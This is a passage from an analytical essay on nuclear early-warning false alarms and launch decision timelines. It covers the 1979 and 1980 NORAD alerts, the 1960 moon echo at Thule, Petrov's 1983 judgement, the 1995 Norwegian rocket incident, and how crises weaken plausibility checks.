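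A later timeline leaves the president much less time. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, assumes a Russian missile that lands after 27 to 30 minutes. By the fourth minute, the warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president between the fourth and ninth minutes, and the head of Strategic Command then briefs the president for one minute on the threat and possible responses. Ground radars confirm the attack only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, and the president must decide by about the seventeenth.

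The president would therefore have about seven minutes after the briefing (compared with 14 to 21 in Marsh's thesis) and perhaps only two after radar confirmation. Blair places radar detection later than Marsh does and allows more time for the launch. In Blair's timeline, about ten minutes pass between the president's decision and the departure of the last land-based missile, because the crews must authenticate the order and then stagger the launches over five minutes. Both timelines are reconstructions, and no real attack has tested either.

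The land-based missiles are the main reason for this hurry. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads have already exploded.

Elapsed time can serve as a plausibility check. Marsh pointed out that if the system predicts an impact in ten minutes and the officers are still debating after fifteen, there was probably no launch.

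Blair also writes that a direct telephone call from the head of Strategic Command to the president may replace the formal procedure. Hart and Goldwater had wanted the judgement that an attack was under way to be separate from the choice of response, and such a call could make one officer responsible for both. Other senior advisers may not join the conference in time. Those who join stay silent unless the president asks for their views, so someone with good reason to doubt the warning might never say so.

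### Assured warning

Assured warning, the policy for shorter-range missiles, puts speed ahead of certainty. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction requires the first message to give the estimated time to impact and the area at risk. Operators correct and refine it later.

Hayes explains that the Army's Joint Tactical Ground Stations, then in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan, received satellite data directly and could pass warnings into the data links of nearby forces. A theatre area counted as fully covered only if two satellites viewed it from different angles, which is called stereo coverage. Two views help operators locate a missile and work out its path, but they do not amount to dual phenomenology, because both satellites detect infrared radiation and the same ground software may process their data.

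However, theatre and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, so a fault could affect both, and a theatre report could reach people watching for a nuclear attack. The 2011 instruction treats it as an error if a theatre unit misclassifies a missile, because the classification triggers actions at higher levels of command. Hayes worries that a centralised system could now spread and amplify a regional mistake within minutes, whereas the looser regional commands of the 1980s might have contained it.

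### Newer sensors and harder targets

Recent wars have given theatre warning crews much more practice. In July 2026, Hayes cited six to 20 missiles for a quiet shift at Buckley, while combatants in a war may fire hundreds in a day. Officials have published nothing comparable to the old conference counts, so outsiders cannot tell how many events the crews now examine and dismiss.

Most of what the Space Force has published is about speed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess states that crews sent warnings "in a matter of minutes" when Iran fired many missiles at once. According to U.S. Space Force's *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy*, crews were much faster by the Iranian attack of October 2024, after improving their procedures and working through delays in the system. Marshall (2025), in *Space Force*, writes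 that the closer integration of two units, Mission Delta 4 and System Delta 84, played a vital part in the response to the attack on Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025. None of these accounts gives a rate of false or missed reports. They are evidence that assured warning has become faster, but they reveal little about how well crews would recognise a false nuclear alarm.

The equipment is changing more slowly. The main satellites still belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, with some from the older Defense Support Program. In April 2025 the Space Force accepted a new mobile ground system meant to keep warning data flowing if an attack destroyed the fixed stations. New Space Economy reports that the first next-generation high-orbit warning satellite had completed environmental testing by August 2025. The service is also developing medium-orbit sensors that would track missiles as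 well as detect launches, according to SIGNAL Media's *Warning Systems Enabled by Medium-Earth Orbit Are Crucial*. Ground radars remain in use alongside the satellites.

Hypersonic weapons make radar confirmation harder because they fly low and stay below a radar's horizon for longer. The Mitchell Institute (2022) warned that China and Russia were fielding fast, low-flying missiles that American ground radars could not track in time to give warning. A warhead 1,000 kilometres up rises above a radar's horizon when it is about 3,700 kilometres away, but a glider at 50 kilometres does so only when it is about 800 kilometres away. At 3 kilometres per second, the glider would cover that distance in four and a half minutes.

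Satellites can still detect the rocket that lifts such a glider, so the first report need not come later, but the second report does. Because the glider can turn in flight, it also has no fixed impact point, which is one of the facts officers use to decide whether a launch threatens North America. Tracking satellites could follow the glider below the radar's horizon, but if they too rely on infrared, their agreement with the warning satellites is weaker evidence than a radar echo.

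Cruise missiles are even harder to detect, because they fly low and have no large rocket plume after launch. Marsh noted in 1985 that the United States had no policy for responding to them. Blair thinks that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected, and Hayes doubts that the present system can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones.

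These weapons also make false alarms harder to dismiss. When a satellite reports an ordinary ballistic missile and the radars find nothing at the expected time, officers have good reason to suspect an error. If the missile might be a low-flying glider, they would expect the radars to find nothing until the last few minutes even in a real attack, so the lack of a radar detection before then is not evidence of a false alarm.

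## Checking whether the picture looks like an attack: the American alerts of 1979 and 1980

From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held four threat assessment conferences. Two concerned displays showing a mass Soviet attack that no sensor had detected. The declassified records show what the officers noticed, how quickly, and what American forces had already done by then.

### Thousands of harmless detections

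In those 18 months, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 held to assess detections that might have threatened North America. All the routine ones followed a real physical event or a change to a sensor. Officers therefore had daily practice at recognising harmless sources of heat, but almost none with false messages created inside the computers, the cause of both mass-attack displays.

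The other two threat assessment conferences began with real objects. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written that day, reports that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Strictly, the duty officers should have started a more urgent call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary, and they considered it. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) says that Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

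Officers dismissed this report before anyone could explain it. Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that there was no sign of a malfunction and that a falling space object now looked less likely as the cause, partly because the software should have recognised one. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the report to a falling rocket body.

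The March 1980 conference was called after Soviet forces fired real missiles from the Kuril Islands in troop training. A missile's early track fits a range of possible impact points, called a threat fan, and one of these fans included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers ended the conference after five minutes, when they had established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began.

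There may have been other cases. In *Daily Report Item*, an undated note, Odom described a seven-minute threat assessment conference caused by a computer mistake at a radar system called PARCS. From the beginning, he considered an attack very unlikely, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence and should not have been the first to report. Odom called this the third such conference that year. Hart and Goldwater list only two for 1979 and two for the first half of 1980, so either the note comes from another year or their list is incomplete.

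### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario simulating a large Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system. The false attack appeared at the same time on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded to Brzezinski the explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter.

NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began alerting forces and verifying the report. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. According to Brown, officials at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed within 60 seconds that the data reaching them directly from the sensors did not match the display. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but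 the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, the conference judged the threat false.

By then, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had taken off without the president or the defence secretary. Brown wrote that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was writing less than two weeks after the event and had access to the records, but he also had reason to reassure the president.

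According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. The missile counts may be compatible, since Brown's figure covers only missiles from submarines, but the conclusions are not. NORAD's reported conclusion should have led to a missile attack conference, and none took place. NORAD officers also told Hart in a briefing that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. The headline quotes three words without the sentence around them. Brown's version of the outcome therefore has better support, although he and the briefers both had an interest in describing a quick and successful check. The difference between six and eight minutes may only reflect different starting points or a delay before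 NORAD's formal assessment.

The best-known story about the November 1979 alert may actually describe the alert of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled Brzezinski's account of a 3 a.m. call from Odom reporting about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates places this in November 1979, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) follows him, but Kimball dates it to June 1980. The hour fits June better, because that alert began before 2:30 a.m., while a contemporary press report summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) puts the November alert in the "morning". Whichever date is right, the story shows that the White House could receive an alarming missile count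 before it received the evidence against it.

According to the National Security Archive, technicians were testing software on NORAD's computers when a simulated attack "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. The Archive says the many accounts that blame someone for loading the wrong tape distort what happened. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had not reproduced the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

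### May and June 1980

The next false warnings came from a different fault. On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the display at the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. Both displays cleared too quickly for anyone to act, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault recurred on 3 June and lasted longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night from three main records: Hart and Goldwater's inquiry, a memorandum from Brown to Carter, and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. The times below are in Eastern Daylight Time, and some are approximate because the records differ by about a minute.

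| Time | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The display has cleared, and crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
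| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
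| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Soon after the first conference began, a display showed 220 land-based missiles as having "already impacted". Anyone at a command post could see this was wrong.

Strategic Air Command began moving its crews within two minutes. Brown explained in his memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), that it did so as a precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater report that the command's staff telephoned NORAD after the numbers jumped and were told that NORAD had no sign of a launch. If so, the command probably gave the order to start engines after the most useful check it could make had found no evidence of an attack.

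The president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), the senior watch officer at the Pentagon held it there because the missiles had disappeared from the display.

The second conference, a threat assessment conference, is harder to explain because the command posts were already convinced that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* describes this explanation as "way too generous" and finds no good reason for either conference. Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because the threat assessment conference had begun, about ten minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false, and the aircraft stayed up for several hours.

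NORAD then installed software to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error reappeared, and the new software did not stop it. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the display at the Pentagon showed 6 and the one at the alternate command post showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again two minutes later.

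This time NORAD formally rejected the report after about three and a half minutes, and the display conference ended soon afterwards. Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that there was no threat assessment conference, although Congress's audit agency later listed one by mistake.

### How zeros became twos

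NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its communication lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. On 3 June, a faulty chip costing about 46 cents began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, in different parts of the message for different command posts. 000 missiles could become 002 at one post and 200 at another.

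The chip was in a small computer called a multiplexer, which turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages. NORAD's own display received the analysis by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD's staff had no display of the outgoing messages, so they could not see what was alarming the recipients.

A bad chip alone should not have caused an alert. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, notes that the messages had none of the standard checks for transmission errors. The engineers had also chosen a test message that would look like an attack if one digit changed.

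Some details remain unexplained. Replacing zeros with twos can produce 200, 220 or 2,020, but not the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the 6 missiles of 6 June. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

### Three reasons to reject the picture

Air Force personnel told the senators' inquiry that all the command posts had recognised the June data as false within minutes. They gave three reasons: no sensor had detected any missiles, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were receiving reports of different attacks.

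The sensors provided the strongest evidence that the alarm was false. Data from the satellites and coastal radars reached officers without passing through NORAD's multiplexer, so they could compare it with NORAD's message and see that only the message showed missiles. Brown wrote that the sensor data and the message appeared on the same boards, which led duty officers to suspect a false alarm from the start.

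The sequence was also wrong. In a real attack, the count would not jump from 2 missiles to 200 in 18 seconds, drop to zero, and return as 2,020 missiles of another type. But a different fault might have produced a steadily growing count in the expected order, and checking the sequence would then have helped officers little.

Comparing displays at different command posts works as a check because they should all show the same attack. At one point on 3 June, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, Strategic Air Command's had shown 2,020 land-based missiles, and NORAD's showed none, so at most one could be right. Officers had to describe their screens to each other because they could not see what other posts were receiving.

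The second and third reasons would have helped much less in November 1979, because the test scenario simulated an attack and so would have followed a believable sequence, and one computer sent it to several posts at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* takes its title from this problem. Officers still had the direct sensor data. If the scenario had entered those channels too, they would have had to rely on telephone calls to the sensor sites, other intelligence, and their own judgement of whether an attack made sense.

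### Did human judgement work?

After the November 1979 alert, Brown told Carter that the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". In October 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the "human part" had correctly evaluated the false information and that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. Borning, who was much more critical of the computers, agreed that the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles.

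Brown trusted the people more than the computers, and the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. The senators had found "an air of confusion" after officers recognised the June data as false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack if the warning had arrived mixed with stray data.

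Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, rejects the reassuring conclusion. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), as the National Security Archive summarises it, treats the alerts as a failure of organisations as well as equipment. Sagan thinks officers might have launched bombers or gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if relations had been worse. He also thinks that defence officials, by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, avoided learning about deeper faults in the command system's design.

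The history of NORAD's computers supports this part of Sagan's argument. Before November 1979, NORAD's staff had seen the danger of testing software on the live system and asked for a separate test computer, but were refused for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that did not meet its needs. Eight contractors and four Air Force offices had shared responsibility for developing the system, which was five years late. GAO attributed the false warnings themselves to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks.

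In *Mad Fiction*, Bruce Blair (2014) calls launch on warning, the policy the warnings served, "accident-prone" and considers official assurances that the risk of a mistaken launch was negligible to be fiction. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said planners had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair thought officers' success in stopping false reports at the lower levels was little evidence of how a president would have handled one that got past them.

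Each side describes a different part of the response. Officers rejected both mass-attack displays, and no conference reached the president, so the check protected the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It did much less to control the first precautions. Bomber crews started their engines twice in June while the direct sensor data showed nothing, and Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had dismissed the report. These steps were reversible, but the Soviet Union might have detected them and raised its own readiness. After the false alert in November, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

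Officers could also expose every fault in the record by checking another source of data, and none of the faults occurred during an acute nuclear confrontation. The record is good evidence that crews can recognise this type of error in peacetime. Sagan's argument about worse circumstances is plausible, but it concerns events that did not happen, so these alerts cannot show whether it is correct.

### What the Air Force changed

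To prevent a repeat of the November alert, NORAD moved software testing to a separate site in Colorado Springs for $16 million. After the June fault, it temporarily switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It then added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the original data, and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts, and an alarm sounded if a message indicated a missile attack.

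The command posts also kept a secure telephone line called "Voice Tell" open between them. It let officers immediately compare what they saw and overrule a false display.

The most important change to the plausibility check came at Strategic Air Command. Its duty officer had previously alerted the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. The new instructions required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors first. NORAD's talking paper describes a similar rule, under which Strategic Air Command would wait for medium or high confidence from NORAD, or for direct sensor data, before changing its posture. This would have prevented both engine starts in June, but in a real attack the bombers would have started slightly later.

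These measures dealt with known faults. GAO expected ambiguous launches like the one from the Kurils to cause false alarms again, because no system could cover every exception. Brown warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause another alert. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system continued to fail after 1980, but the failures no longer triggered alert measures.

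## Judging whether an attack makes sense: 1960, 1983 and 1995

When false mass attacks appeared on American displays in 1979 and 1980, officers could check the sensors, which had detected nothing. That check helps less when a sensor has responded to something real. An American radar picked up the moon in 1960, a Soviet satellite picked up sunlight in 1983, and a Russian radar picked up a research rocket in 1995. In these cases, the people on duty had to consider whether an attack was likely and whether it would look like what the sensor had detected.

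### The moon over Greenland

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a chain of large radars built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, had been in limited operation for less than a week when the moon rose into its beams on 5 October 1960. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that this set off alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the warning came with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. The system's designers had not considered echoes from the moon, so that figure could not allow for them.

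Commonplace Facts (2025) and Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* tell a popular version of the story, in which NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. In this version, Slemon called off the alert because Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York and the Soviets would hardly bomb their own leader. The question would have been sensible, since the answer did not depend on the radar.

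Older accounts give a different reason. In *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report that the computers predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Air Defense Command's history gives the same account. *Time*, describing a television reconstruction broadcast while Kennedy was president, adds that the computers showed no launch point either. None of these accounts mentions Khrushchev. They are brief, so Slemon may still have asked about him, but the evidence that his question decided the matter is poor.

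The lack of predicted impact points was only limited evidence of a false alarm, because Thule did not yet have the tracking radar that would help to predict them. The timing was better evidence. The moon crossed the lower of the radar's two fan-shaped beams and reached the upper one 20 minutes later. The system was expected to give about 15 minutes' warning, so real missiles should have landed before then. It is unclear whether anyone at NORAD noticed this at the time.

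### The night of 26 September 1983

The Soviet early-warning satellites, known as Oko ("eye"), formally entered service in December 1982. They watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. A computer processed their signals and determined whether a launch had occurred, and the crew at the control centre, Serpukhov-15 near Moscow, could also look at the sensor images. Podvig writes in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that the designers took particular pride in having computers make the assessment instead of people.

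Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command that night. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs and regularly worked shifts at the centre to keep up with the system. Shortly after midnight the computer reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Within minutes it reported four more, and the alert level rose to "missile attack".

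The alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, and Podvig thinks it went on through the whole chain to the General Staff. Petrov could not stop it. His job was to tell his superiors within about ten minutes whether it was real.

His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The display gave the detection the highest reliability grade. The crew also tried to confirm the launch by eye. Podvig writes that this visual check did not confirm a launch, whereas Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented visual verification. Seeing no rocket flame would have been strong evidence against the alarm if the view of the missile field was clear, but almost no evidence if cloud filled it. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off cloud tops, so both accounts may be partly right, and the crew may have seen no flame without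 being able to rule one out.

The satellite picture was still worth checking because it did not pass through the program that had raised the alarm, which was at fault. A commission reportedly found that the software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting. The equipment check could not have revealed this error because nothing had broken.

Chatham House adds that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first, although Russia Matters attributes the alarm to a single satellite, Cosmos 1382. Even matching readings would have added little evidence of an attack, since the satellites were not independent of each other.

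Petrov called the army's command centre and reported that the alarm was false.

### Were his reasons sound?

The crew could see that the system had reported five launches, that the equipment seemed to work, and that the picture showed no flame. Petrov inferred the rest of his case, later explaining that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely, that the Americans would not start a war with so few missiles, and that the warning system was still unproven.

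Petrov's view that an attack was unlikely was reasonable, though a surprise attack was still possible. Soviet officers generally expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, and in late September there was tension but neither of these. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board, and GBH (2017) reports that hardliners in the Kremlin were increasingly convinced an American attack was imminent.

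The small number of missiles was also a good reason to doubt the warning. Petrov's superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles from one base could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. They were a poor choice for killing its leaders by surprise because they would take about half an hour to arrive. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) note in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that the United States was planning to deploy Pershing II missiles much closer, in Europe.

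However, the count had just risen from one to five, and Petrov could not know that it would stop there. A large attack may look small for the first few minutes. His briefings also probably described only part of American planning. Wainstein and colleagues show that American officials had long wanted to give the president smaller options than an all-out strike. A limited strike in peacetime would still have been very strange, so the argument from numbers depended partly on his belief that a surprise attack was unlikely. The argument also could not rule out an accidental launch of five real missiles.

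Petrov's distrust of Oko had the best support. The system had gone into service before it was fully ready, and he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Chatham House mentions that 12 of the satellites had already failed, but this is weak evidence that the system was prone to false alarms, since a failed satellite would miss launches rather than report false ones. Petrov's experience with the software was more relevant. The high reliability grade also made him suspicious, because he thought the system was technically incapable of that much certainty under the conditions.

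Some accounts add that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, and Russia Matters lists this among Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false. Physics Today notes, however, that the radars would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. A radar on the Kola peninsula, in north-western Russia, is nearly 7,000 kilometres from Montana, so the missiles would have stayed below its horizon for roughly their first ten minutes of flight. The lack of a detection during those minutes was no evidence either way, and Petrov was almost out of time when they ended.

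Petrov later said he had thought the odds were 50/50. If so, he reported the alarm as false with more certainty than he felt. In the worked example, an even chance of attack would be far too low to justify launching missiles, but more than enough to justify reversible precautions. His superiors might have wanted to know about his doubts, but a hesitant report could have encouraged them to take a false alarm seriously.

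It is hard to be sure what Petrov thought at the time. Investigators reproached him for not writing down the details immediately, and the public account depends largely on interviews he gave years later. Podvig sees no reason to doubt his honesty, but even an honest witness who turned out to be right may remember his reasoning as clearer than it was. Petrov's admission that he was unsure is more believable because it goes against that tendency.

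### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

According to the standard account, given in NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, Petrov's decision may have prevented all-out nuclear war. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, says it was Petrov's job to alert his superiors, so readers could easily assume that they would have known nothing unless he called.

Podvig's reconstruction of the chain of command contradicts this. The alarm had already been transmitted outside the building, and it would have had to pass through three higher command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, before anyone acted on it.

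These centres had dealt with false attack warnings before. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode while demonstrating the system to a senior party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a radar system processed the track of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Soviet commanders did not begin the retaliation procedure in either case.

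If the General Staff had believed the 1983 alarm, it would next have sought the preliminary command, which made a launch possible. According to Podvig, if the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff agreed, they would send the command from portable terminals called Cheget, often called nuclear briefcases. Because the command did not order a launch, the leaders did not need to be nearly certain of an attack before sending it.

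The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions to confirm the attack, and even then the leaders could choose not to retaliate. If the leadership was lost, a reserve command post could order a launch, but it too had to confirm the explosions first.

Soviet planners accepted this delay partly because they had little choice. They had no radars abroad to detect missiles early, and satellites did not add enough time to change the decision. They also expected enough weapons to survive. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack but could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

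On 26 September 1983, a mistaken preliminary command would have left Soviet forces ready to fire and waiting for explosions that never came. The main dangers would have been an American reaction to any signs of higher readiness and another accident while the forces were in that state.

Podvig concludes that the danger of the incident "is somewhat exaggerated". His argument has gaps, as he partly acknowledges. There are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, so the lack of evidence that the General Staff considered acting does not show that it never did. The leaders had the technical means to launch on warning, though their plans did not rely on it. In 2022 Podvig was certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called this only likely. He accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack.

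Chatham House considers the incident more dangerous, writing that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". That is hard to reconcile with its statement that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch under attack, not on warning. Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains what would have had to happen between the alarm and a launch. Petrov had to contradict his computer's warning to give his superiors a correct assessment early, but they would have had several chances to discover the mistake without him.

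### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, to announce the launch of a research rocket between 15 January and 10 February. The letter gave the launch site and the areas where parts of the rocket would fall. A radar crew with this information could have identified the rocket at once, but the letter probably never reached the crew at Olenegorsk, the early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Chatham House cites one claim that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass the letter on and another that it was lost in the post.

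The rocket, a Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the northern lights, took off from the Norwegian island of Andøya on 25 January 1995. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres. It was much larger than anything previously launched from the site, so it may have looked more suspicious to a crew used to smaller Norwegian rockets. On radar it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile.

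Politically, an attack made little sense. The Cold War was over, and the United States and Russia had agreed a year earlier to stop aiming their missiles at each other. A single missile was also an even less likely way to start a war than the five Petrov saw. But Chatham House reports that the Russians considered whether it might be the first step of a surprise attack, a high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse. They also considered an attack on the submarine bases of the Kola peninsula.

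A single missile would fit the first of these theories very well. An inventive officer can think of a purpose for almost any number of missiles, so the number is evidence against an attack only if the officer has a fairly definite idea of what an attacker would be trying to do.

The alarm reached at least one command centre in Moscow, but how much further it went is disputed. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget terminal to talk to military leaders during the incident. Many accounts repeat the claim that this was the first time a Soviet or Russian leader had activated the terminal in response to an alert.

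Podvig thinks it probably did not happen. No disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. Other official information about the incident was also unreliable. On the day of the launch, the news agency Interfax quoted a defence ministry source as saying that Russian missile defences had intercepted the rocket. Russia had no missile defences in the area, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

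Chatham House leaves the question open, noting that official documents are scarce. The published evidence favours Podvig, since the main support for the dramatic version is Yeltsin's own word, and he may have wanted to show that his forces were ready. If Yeltsin did use the terminal, the standard procedure would have allowed him and the military leaders only to issue a preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so.

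The incident still exposed a serious weakness in the check. Nothing suggests that the radar malfunctioned, and the rocket was real, so neither an equipment check nor a second sensor would have shown that it was harmless. The crew needed information that another part of their government may already have had. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

### Operators who expected errors

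Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems as one factor that reduced the danger of false alarms. Computers and communication links broke down, and both radars and satellites gave misleading readings because of natural phenomena. Operators knew this, so they tended to interpret an ambiguous signal as another malfunction.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one, at division level, obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

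Those who disbelieved the warning were right, but the same disbelief during a real attack would have left most of the missile force unprepared. That risk was less serious for the Soviet Union while it planned to retaliate after the first explosions. A government that intends to fire before impact, as Russia's current doctrine permits, needs its officers to believe a true warning within minutes. It therefore has a strong reason to build a more reliable warning system, but officers who have seen fewer false alarms will be less likely to doubt the next one.

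## How a crisis weakens the check

In 1983, Petrov dismissed an alarm partly because he thought an attack out of nowhere was unlikely. An officer who receives the same alarm during an acute crisis cannot make that argument. The officer may also have less evidence, because commanders tend to ask for less proof as tension rises.

Accepting weaker evidence in a crisis is reasonable up to a point. By Bayes' rule, the more likely an attack was beforehand, the less sensor evidence is needed to reach a given probability. In the worked example, the odds of an attack on any given day are about 1,200 times higher in the crisis month than in ordinary times. Even then, reaching the 95 per cent probability that might justify a launch takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5,700. A single alarm has a ratio of only 137, but an alarm confirmed by radar is enough. Commanders who stop waiting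 for the radar because of the crisis relax the requirement much further than the crisis justifies.

### NORAD's two-of-three rule

Bruce Blair's account of NORAD's Cold War practice, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, shows how a crisis could weaken the check. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two indicating an attack were enough for high confidence. In quiet times, intelligence gave no sign of war, so both satellites and radars had to indicate an attack. In a crisis, intelligence already counted as one positive indication, so either satellites or radars alone could supply the second.

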